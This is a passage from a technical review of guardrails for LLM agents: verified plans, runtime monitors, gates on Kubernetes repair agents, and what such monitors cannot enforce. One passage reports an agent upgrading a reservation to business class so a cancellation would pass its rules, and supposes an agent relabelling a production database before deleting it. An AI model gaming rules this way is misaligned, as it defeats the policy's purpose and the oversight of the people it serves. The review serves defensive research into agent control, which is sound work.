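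This restriction matters for infrastructure, where plans often have to wait. The server replacement plan could not poll the new server every ten seconds. An engineer would have to put the waiting inside a tool whose contract requires it to return "up" or "failed" within, say, ten minutes. The plan would then be guaranteed to end only if the tool met that contract. The language does allow a plan to repeat an action for each item in a list, which is safe because the list is finite.

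### Repairs and reusable sub-plans

If a plan fails a check, the language model receives an error identifying the problem and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove. That may be acceptable for retail returns, where a runtime monitor can still block bad calls, but an engineer would probably not want an agent to delete databases using a plan that never passed every check.

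Longer plans are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The verifier checks each sub-plan separately against its own contract. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the verifier uses only the sub-plan's contract when it checks the larger plan. A company could write a sub-plan that finds a backup, confirms it and deletes the database, so that agents would not have to write the backup check into every plan.

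Sub-plans made a large difference when GPT-5.4-mini planned the airline tasks:

| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a plan | 11 states | 8 states |
| Plans verified on the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Plans verified within eight retries | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |

Without sub-plans, many plans kept breaking the rules because fixing a violation meant redesigning the whole plan. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which are easier to fix.

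### What a monitor can block and what it cannot force

A proof about a plan is useful only if the agent follows the plan. In Soteria's usual mode, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart but can call any tool. A runtime monitor therefore checks each call before it runs, by adding it to the log of earlier calls and testing whether the extended log would break a rule. If the agent tried to delete a database without checking for a backup, the monitor would block the call and report which rule it would break. The monitor works with actual values and does not need a theorem prover, so it adds almost no delay.

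Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in a fully verified plan. If an airline customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup even though it is harmless. That would be frustrating in customer service, but strict mode is probably the better choice for changes to production systems.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a mechanism that can only monitor a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties, because it has access only to what has happened so far. The paper contrasted such monitors with compilers and theorem provers, which can analyze all of a program's possible executions before it runs.

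One of Soteria's rules for file work shows the difference. After writing a file, the agent must read it back to confirm the result:

∀ w : write_file. ∃ r : read_file. w ≺ r ∧ r.path = w.path

The read comes after the write, so a monitor that blocked writes for a missing read would block every write. If the agent never reads the file, there is no bad call to block. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) makes the same point about a monitor for bookings, which can prevent a wrong action but "cannot force a right one," so the errors that remain are omissions.

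Soteria enforces this rule mainly before execution. Dafny must prove that every path that writes a file also reads that file before the plan ends. When the task finishes, the monitor checks the rule again against the actual log. This final check can detect a missing read but cannot perform it.

Infrastructure plans have many follow-ups like this, such as turning deletion protection back on after a change or running a test query after restoring a database. Being able to check these in advance is the strongest reason to verify a plan as well as monitor it. But the proof assumes that the plan reaches one of its end states. Soteria stops the run if a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, and a run that stops after turning deletion protection off may leave it off.

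A monitor could enforce part of the read-back rule as a safety property by blocking each new write until the agent has read the previous file back. The agent could still finish without reading back the final file, unless the monitor could also act when the agent tries to finish. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes the theory behind such monitors, which can enforce more than safety properties because they can hold back the program's actions and insert others.

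### Results on 207 tasks

Soteria's developers compared it with four alternatives on tasks from three benchmarks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which tests long sequences of tool calls. One alternative had no guardrail. NeMo Guardrails used the language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked written rules at runtime.

Soteria broke no rules with any of the four language models, while the alternatives broke between 5 and 42 per benchmark. Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so the share of tasks completed without a violation is more informative than the violation count. Each cell below gives the best result from the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's.

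| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Without a guardrail, it completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), but only five (11.6%) without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed eight (18.6%), all without violations. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations do. Failing to read a file back often does no harm, but deleting a database without a backup may be worse than failing the task.

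These results come from single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and, to save money, allowed Soteria only three retries. Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Soteria cost more per task in customer service because it made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus, planning took a median of 2.67 seconds per turn. Soteria cost less on Toolathlon, where each task needed only one plan. The last two columns below show the cost per task divided by the share of tasks completed without a violation, using the most successful alternative for each benchmark.

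| Opus 4.6 | Alternative, per task | Soteria, per task | Alternative, per clean success | Soteria, per clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.34 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

Much of Opus's improvement in retail probably came from having a plan at all. Without a guardrail, Opus often gathered the right information and then handed the customer to a human. It took the required action in 57% of the tasks that needed one. With Soteria it did so every time, because the plan specified which action to take and when.

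### The monitor did most of the safety work

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: clean successes | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
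| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification before execution prevented only three violations with each language model. Some plans did not pass every check, and the agents could deviate from those that did. Agents in the TraceFix experiment also failed to follow protocols that had passed TLC. Soteria's strict mode is meant to prevent such deviations, but the Soteria experiment did not test that mode.

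The monitor removed all the remaining violations and increased the number of tasks completed without one. With Gemini, the overall completion rate stayed at 62%, while the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 38% to 62%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that blocking bad actions can help an agent finish its task, because some of those actions would have left the data in a state the agent could not recover from.

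The experiment did not test the monitor without a verified plan, so it cannot show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. A team deciding whether to write formal plans would most want to know this.

### Monitors without a verified plan

Agent-C, which makes the language model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one, helped both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude's rule compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% and its task-completion score from 71.8% to 75.2%. An agent can therefore comply perfectly without a verified plan, at least with rules about what must happen before a call. Soteria's developers cite Agent-C but did not include it in their comparison.

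AgentSpec does not need a plan either. Each of its rules has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "before a transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, ask the user." *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports that the system stopped over 90% of unsafe code from running in tests. With a simulated household robot, it prevented every hazardous task, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating a rule's condition took one to three milliseconds.

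AgentSpec rules can also run a predefined action when the agent tries to finish. In principle, such a rule could read a file back if the agent had not. The Soteria paper describes its AgentSpec setup as checking rules before each tool call and does not mention this trigger. If the setup did not use it, the comparison underestimates what AgentSpec can do on Toolathlon, where several rules require follow-up actions.

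AgentSpec rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules protected only the configuration files named in the examples and missed similar ones. A rule for the robot was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering plants. Errors like these could leave a new production database unprotected or stop an agent from deleting anything.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) formally verifies the monitor's code rather than the agent's plan. A language model writes the monitor as a Python function, and a verifier called Nagini proves that the function meets a set of formal constraints. At runtime, another call to a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's activity. A function that correctly blocks deletions in production would still allow one if the language model wrongly extracted "staging" as the environment.

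VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on agents from 53.5% to zero, but the rate was already zero before the researchers added formal verification, so the test could not show any benefit from the proof. The monitor's response to violations clearly affected how many tasks agents completed. They completed 44.6% when it blocked a tool call without explanation, and 63.3% when it also identified the broken policy and requested a new plan. No attacks succeeded in either case.

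This helps explain the "verifier tax," the finding in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) that agents rarely completed a task safely after a check had blocked them. In that study, a small language model judged its own proposed actions, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. Agents completed at most 21% of the tasks in which a check had intervened. Soteria used more capable language models, a deterministic monitor, and a plan that shows the agent what to do next. The low completion rates in *The Verifier Tax* may therefore come from weak verifiers and poor guidance rather than from blocking itself.

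### How good are the rules?

Soteria's developers spent a few hours on each benchmark's rules. A language model drafted the formulas and tool contracts, and they checked these against the policy clause by clause. The result was 24 formulas for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. The work took far less time than the 21 person-months AWS spent on ShardStore, but rules about the order of tool calls are also much simpler than a model of a storage system.

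While auditing the results, the researchers corrected mistakes in some formulas and added missing ones. A company would usually have to find such errors before an agent acted, without completed test runs to learn from.

Some of the final formulas are still weaker than the English rules or leave out obvious dangers. The paper prints them in shortened form, so the versions that ran may be stricter.

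| Rule | What the printed formula would allow |
|---|---|
| Pay $100 per passenger for a canceled flight and $50 for a delayed one | $100 per passenger for a delay |
| Authenticate the customer before changing an order | A change after a customer lookup that failed |
| A database DELETE command must include a WHERE clause | "WHERE 1=1", which deletes every row |
| Delete nothing in a production namespace | Any deletion in a production namespace without "prod" in its name |
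| Set the number of running copies between 0 and 500 | Zero copies, which takes the service offline |

The last two rules are for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. The 43 Toolathlon tasks involved terminals, files and documents, so the evaluation probably tested these two rules little or not at all.

An agent can also follow every rule and still defeat the purpose of the policy. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then canceled it. The benchmark gave it full credit. *Soteria* counts the missing check for flown flights as a violation and calls the upgrade an unintended workaround, but none of the 24 printed airline rules forbids the upgrade. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after upgrading it and checked for flown flights, the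 cancellation would have satisfied every rule. An infrastructure agent could similarly relabel a production database as a test database before deleting it.

The tool contracts have to be right too. The monitor compares each tool's result with its contract, so it can detect that a supposedly deleted database still exists, but not an effect that the contract leaves out, such as the loss of the database's snapshots.

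## Kubernetes: checking the controllers and the agents that repair clusters

Soteria's verifier does not model other programs running at the same time as the plan, but on Kubernetes such programs are always running. Kubernetes runs applications on a cluster of machines called nodes. Each application consists of pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on a node. An engineer or agent declares a desired state, such as six pods of a web shop. Programs called controllers continually compare the cluster with that declaration and correct any difference. The deployment controller creates missing pods, and the scheduler chooses a node for each one. An autoscaler changes the number of pods as the load changes, and an optional descheduler evicts badly placed pods. Any of these controllers may react to a step in an agent's plan.

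### Pods that never settle

Liu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Kivi*, collected 16 Kubernetes failures that arose from interactions between controllers, between a controller's own settings, or between controllers and events such as maintenance. In one case, pods moved around the cluster forever. The smallest version needs three nodes and six pods. Suppose nodes A and B are spot machines, which are cheap but which the cloud provider may take back, and node C is an ordinary on-demand machine. Two rules spread the pods:

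- The numbers of pods on any two nodes may differ by at most one.
- The numbers of pods on spot and on-demand machines may differ by at most one.

Six pods cannot satisfy both rules. The second rule requires three pods on C and three on A and B together, so one of those two has at most one pod, which is at least two fewer than C.

The scheduler treats the rules as preferences, so it places all six pods anyway. The descheduler treats the same rules as strict.

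| Pods on A, B and C | Broken rule | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | Spot machines have four pods and the on-demand machine has two | The descheduler evicts a pod from A, and the scheduler puts its replacement on C |
| 1, 2, 3 | C has two more pods than A | The descheduler evicts a pod from C, and the scheduler puts its replacement on A |

The cluster is then back in the state shown in the first row. The scheduler could choose other nodes, but every arrangement of six pods breaks one of the rules, so the evictions would continue.

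If each replacement starts before the next eviction, at least five pods are always running, so a safety property that requires five would hold. However, the pods never settle permanently, which violates the property F(G(no pod moves)).

### Kivi searches small clusters

Kivi uses Spin to find such failures. An engineer supplies the cluster's configuration files, chooses properties from a library, and lists possible events, such as a node failure. Kivi fills in hand-written templates for six controllers and searches their interleavings. The templates contain about 1,850 lines, compared with roughly 9,600 in the corresponding Kubernetes source code.

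The search starts with the smallest possible cluster and adds nodes and pods until it finds a violation or reaches a limit. Liu and colleagues based the limit on eight of the failures they had collected, none of which needed more than three nodes and six pods to appear. They doubled the largest values they had seen, which gave a limit of six nodes of each type and six pods per node.

On a laptop, Kivi finished most of the eight cases within 100 seconds and all within 25 minutes. When the researchers skipped the small clusters, all three cases they tried ran for more than 10,000 seconds at 50 nodes or fewer. Kivi found the right violation in all eight cases and reported no violations in eight corrected configurations. It also exposed two new bugs in the descheduler's code. One causes the endless evictions described above, because the descheduler considers each spreading rule separately and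 cannot detect that the rules conflict. Users had previously discussed only configuration workarounds for this problem.

Liu and colleagues used the same eight failures to set Kivi's search limit and to test the tool, which weakens the accuracy result. A limit based on known bugs can be too low to reveal others, as with Zave's drafts of Chord, which passed checks with five machines and failed with six. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Kivi may miss failures that depend on absolute numbers, such as an application that fails only under a very large number of requests.

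Kivi also treats each pass through a controller's loop as atomic, so it could miss a race like DynamoDB's. To check liveness, it raises an alarm when eviction and redeployment alternate three times, without proving that they would continue forever. A plan that moves four pods off a node one at a time could therefore trigger a false alarm.

### Anvil proves that a controller reaches the declared state

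Kivi checks formal models of several controllers together. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), instead prove a property of one controller's actual code. They use Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust that works much like Dafny. The property, which they call eventually stable reconciliation, is a liveness property that must hold for every possible declaration d:

G( G(d is the declared state) → F(G(the cluster matches d)) )

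The formula means that whenever the declaration stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and keeps matching it. The F(G(…)) at the end rules out oscillation. A cluster that matched the declaration every few minutes and drifted away in between would satisfy G(F(…)) but not F(G(…)).

The paper's main example is a controller for ZooKeeper that creates a network service, then a configuration, then the application. If the controller crashes after creating the service, it restarts, detects the service, and creates the application without checking whether the configuration exists. It never creates the configuration, no matter how many times it runs.

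Two automated testing tools found 70 bugs in 16 popular controllers that stopped a cluster from ever reaching its declared state, 69% of all the bugs the tools found. Lamport's observation that systems more often do something wrong than fail to act does not seem to hold for Kubernetes controllers, so liveness deserves more attention than engineers usually give it in plans that run on Kubernetes.

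The proof allows the controller to crash and its requests to fail any number of times, but assumes that these faults eventually stop. Without that assumption, a controller could crash during every attempt, so no controller would satisfy the property. Unlike Kivi's search, the proof does not depend on trying clusters up to a chosen size.

Sun and colleagues wrote and verified controllers for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. The work took about 2.5 person-months per controller and produced 23,975 lines of proof for 3,940 lines of code. The first proof took about two person-months, and the other two took about two person-weeks each because the team could reuse its approach. Adding a feature to the FluentBit controller took less than a day on average, including the changes to the proof.

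The proofs exposed four bugs in early versions of the ZooKeeper and RabbitMQ controllers. Widely used controllers had bugs similar to two of these. RabbitMQ's official controller could give the network services of two separate RabbitMQ clusters the same name. The controller would then change the shared service to suit one cluster, change it back to suit the other, and repeat forever. The team noticed the problem when they could not prove that the service would stay as declared.

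Tests found one more bug after the proofs were complete. The team's description of ZooKeeper's interface had left out what happens when ZooKeeper is misconfigured, and the controller could get stuck in that case. The proofs also do not cover conflicts with custom controllers that Anvil does not model.

Testing can find many controller bugs without a proof. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported 46 serious safety and liveness bugs in ten controllers, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. But extensive fault-injection tests had missed the ZooKeeper bug that the proof exposed, because the bug appears only with particular timing and workloads.

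Such bugs can also be hard to fix. *Garen* (2026) examined 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that many remained unresolved. Developers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes would break compatibility or slow the system down. Garen makes each round of corrections atomic, much as Younas did when repairing the formal model of the DynamoDB race.

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026), a cluster manager for short-lived programs that start on demand, uses TLA+ to check its design. Its liveness result assumes that all the controllers in the chain are repeatedly connected for long enough to pass a message from one end to the other.

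These projects check the software that runs the cluster, not an agent's plan. Kivi comes closest to checking a plan because its formal model already includes events such as creating an application, scaling it and taking a node down for maintenance. An engineer could add an agent's steps to that model as another process.

### Limits on repair agents

Developers of repair agents have mostly relied on gates, which are checks that an action must pass before it reaches the cluster. A gate needs no formal model of the other controllers. In Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, a language model or a conventional program can propose a repair, but only a separate program can change the cluster. It accepts four kinds of action:

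| Action | Limit per repair |
|---|---|
| Add pods | One pod |
| Give containers more processing power | 0.1 CPU |
| Evict pods | One pod |
| Return to an earlier version of the application | No added capacity |

ARBITER rejects actions that are in the wrong format, exceed these limits or have forbidden targets. It then checks the rest against the live cluster. A new pod must fit within the quota, and an eviction must respect the disruption budget, which limits how many of an application's pods may be unavailable at once. ARBITER also limits how many repairs can run at the same time.

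After adding a pod or processing power, ARBITER monitors whether the pods stay ready and restores the previous settings if they do not. It has no such monitor for evictions or for returning to an earlier version.

The researchers tested ARBITER on a four-node cluster running a benchmark social network with about 25 services. In ten runs, they released a faulty version of one service. A conventional planner restored the earlier version every time, after about 80 seconds on average. In the five runs where the fault used a lot of processing power, Kubernetes' autoscaler added pods running the same faulty code. In the other five, the fault slowed responses without using much processing power, and the autoscaler did nothing.

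Another test slowed a service deep inside the application, so the delay appeared at the entry point. Claude Sonnet and the conventional planner chose the right service to repair in all five runs, while the autoscaler never did. The median 99th-percentile response time was 2.39 seconds with the conventional planner, 3.12 seconds with the autoscaler and 4.39 seconds with Sonnet. The result with Sonnet may have been slower because the repair could not start until the model had answered.

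The gates allowed 77 of 78 recorded proposals from language models and rejected one that asked for three extra pods. They also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as a request to delete a whole section of the cluster. These results show that the gates enforce their rules, but not how much harm they prevent, because Habibi and Leon-Garcia did not run the same agent without them. ARBITER also requires approval for each repair, but the test script automatically approved plans that passed validation.

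### Seven actions instead of a command line

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) compared restricted agents with an unrestricted one. A microreboot restarts only the failing part of a system, which is risky when services depend heavily on one another. In records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

The restricted agents can use only seven actions: restart a service, drain its traffic, restore its traffic, cut off an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of pods, or restore an earlier configuration. Each action has a rule for repeating, reversing or compensating for it if a repair fails partway through. A conventional algorithm uses recent requests to identify the services involved in the failure, and a small trusted program rejects actions on any others. If the program rejects a plan, it returns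 the reason, and the agent can try again up to three times.

Three GPT-4 agents diagnose the fault, plan the repair and review the plan. In the experiments, a repair counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

| What the agents could use | Harmful repairs, simulated incidents | Harmful repairs, live social network |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and other raw tools | 77 of 100 | 27 of 30 |
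| Seven actions | 24 of 100 | 0 of 30 |
| Seven actions, with a reviewing agent | 4 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

The difference in the live tests is too large to be due to chance, although 0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The simulated results are less certain because they depend on an estimate of how harm spreads between services, which Bindschaedler calibrated to the agents' behavior. But they suggest that permitted actions can still cause harm when an agent uses them in the wrong situation.

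The system offers little or no gain in speed for a single failure. Kubernetes took about 10 seconds to restart services that do not receive outside traffic directly, while the agents took about 23 seconds, including 13 seconds for the language model. The trusted program added 0.1 seconds.

### Undoing a bad repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a multi-agent system that can undo a repair. Bindschaedler describes its approach as undo and retry, with a safety requirement called "transactional no-regression." In effect, a failed attempt should not leave the system worse than before. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, compares this requirement to the rollback mechanisms in conventional cloud software. Bindschaedler discusses the trade-offs between undo and a fixed list of actions but did not test them against each other.

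Undo lets agents use a wider range of actions than a fixed list allows, but it requires a snapshot of the earlier state. A snapshot of Kubernetes settings can restore the number of pods, but it cannot restore a deleted database unless the snapshot also includes the database's data. Without a limit on attempts or a record of what has failed, an agent could also keep trying the same repair and undoing it forever, making no progress.

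### Oracle's proposed policy check

Cloud companies are also promoting checks that can block agents' actions. In a company article, Oracle proposes a design that turns each operation in an agent's plan into facts, such as the type of action, whether the target is in production, who requested it and whether anyone approved it. A conventional program compares these facts with the customer's rules and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A language model may help draft the rules but does not make the decision.

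The design also includes a check for conflicts, missing cases and rules that can never apply, before anyone uses the rules. Oracle claims that the approach could reduce risk, make decisions more consistent and help with audits. The article describes a concept and reports no tests, so there is no evidence for these claims yet. Oracle acknowledges that the result depends on the quality of the rules and the accuracy of the facts. As with a policy check on a Terraform plan, the rules could miss a production server that has no production label.

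### A repair that passes every gate and never lasts

Suppose a shop runs on three pods, each with one CPU, and an agent has to keep response times below 300 milliseconds. The pods use 1.4 CPUs in total. The autoscaler keeps the smallest number of pods for which average use is at most 50%, which is three pods at 47% each. But requests also spend time waiting for a slow payment service, and the shop needs four pods to handle all the waiting requests quickly enough. With gates like ARBITER's, the following can happen:

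1. Responses are too slow with three pods, so the agent asks for one more. The request is within the limit, the quota allows ten pods, and no other repair is running. Every gate passes.
2. Responses are fast enough with four pods. The new pod is ready, so the rollback monitor leaves it in place, and the repair ends successfully.
3. Average CPU use is now 35%. Three pods would still be below 50%, so the autoscaler removes one.
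4. Responses become too slow again, and the agent starts another repair.

To catch this problem, the engineer needs to check F(G(responses are fast enough)), which has the same form as the goal in Anvil's property. Checking that every plan eventually ends would miss the problem, because each repair finishes. Checking G(F(responses are fast enough)), which suited the DynamoDB outage, would also miss it, because responses recover after every repair.

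A model checker could find this loop with very few states, but the formal model would have to include four things:

- **The autoscaler's rule and target.** A program can read the target from the cluster's configuration.
- **How the number of pods affects response times.** This has to come from measurements.
- **What makes the agent act again.** A formal model of a single repair would stop at step 2.
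- **Fairness for the agent.** Otherwise the formal model also allows the agent to do nothing while the shop stays slow, and the model checker could report that instead of the loop.

The effect on response times is the hardest information to supply. Kivi represents the pods' CPU use but not traffic. If nobody knows how many pods the shop needs, the formal model can include both the case where four pods are enough and the case where they are too few. The model checker would then report the loop as possible, and an engineer could take measurements to find out whether it actually occurs.

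Habibi and Leon-Garcia list avoiding oscillation as a requirement for ARBITER. ARBITER limits how often its control loop runs. It also records the results of earlier repairs, but its conventional planner does not use those records, and the gates do not check for a repeating pattern. A gate could do so with a rule such as "add a pod to the same service at most three times a day." This is a safety property, so a runtime monitor that keeps a log, as Soteria's does, could enforce it. The rule would end the oscillation but leave the shop slow, so it should also alert an engineer. The lasting repair is to raise the autoscaler's minimum to four pods, which is not one of ARBITER's four actions.

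### A repair that waits forever

A gate can also approve a step that can never finish. To move a pod off an overloaded node, ARBITER waits until a spare pod is ready before evicting the old one. In another of Kivi's cases, a cluster has two nodes in one zone and one in another, and strict rules require pods to be spread evenly across nodes and across zones. Five pods fit, but the scheduler cannot place a sixth without breaking a rule. If five pods were already running there, the spare would be the sixth, so the move could not finish.

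If the shop already has five pods, a request for a spare can pass the quota and the one-pod limit. But the spare never starts, so a plan that waits for it gets stuck. A timeout would end the wait without relieving the overloaded node. To predict the problem, a checker needs the nodes' labels, the spreading rules and the current location of the pods. The cluster provides all of these as structured data, so no language model has to translate them.

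Such questions can be much harder when pods have rules about which other pods they must run near. *Pod-Deployability in Kubernetes with Inter-Pod Affinity Constraints is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) proves that deciding whether pods can be deployed under these rules is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A checker may therefore have to limit cluster size or stop after a set time, and treat an unfinished search as undecided.

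Bindschaedler's system rules out some deadlocks without a search. Each repair must lock the services it will change, and the trusted program always takes locks in the same order, so two repairs cannot each hold a lock that the other needs. The program also rechecks a repair's assumptions just before committing it, which reduces the risk of acting on outdated information. But the locks apply only to repairs that go through the trusted program. The autoscaler does not take them, so it could still remove the pod that a repair has just added.

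Gates are still necessary after a model checker has approved a plan, because the quota or the number of healthy pods may change before the plan runs. The model checker can run less often than the gates, because the shop's loop comes from the combination of the agent's repair rule and the autoscaler's settings, not from anything unusual in one plan. The agent has only four kinds of action, so an engineer could check each one against the cluster's controllers in advance and repeat the check when the configuration changes, while the gates test every repair.
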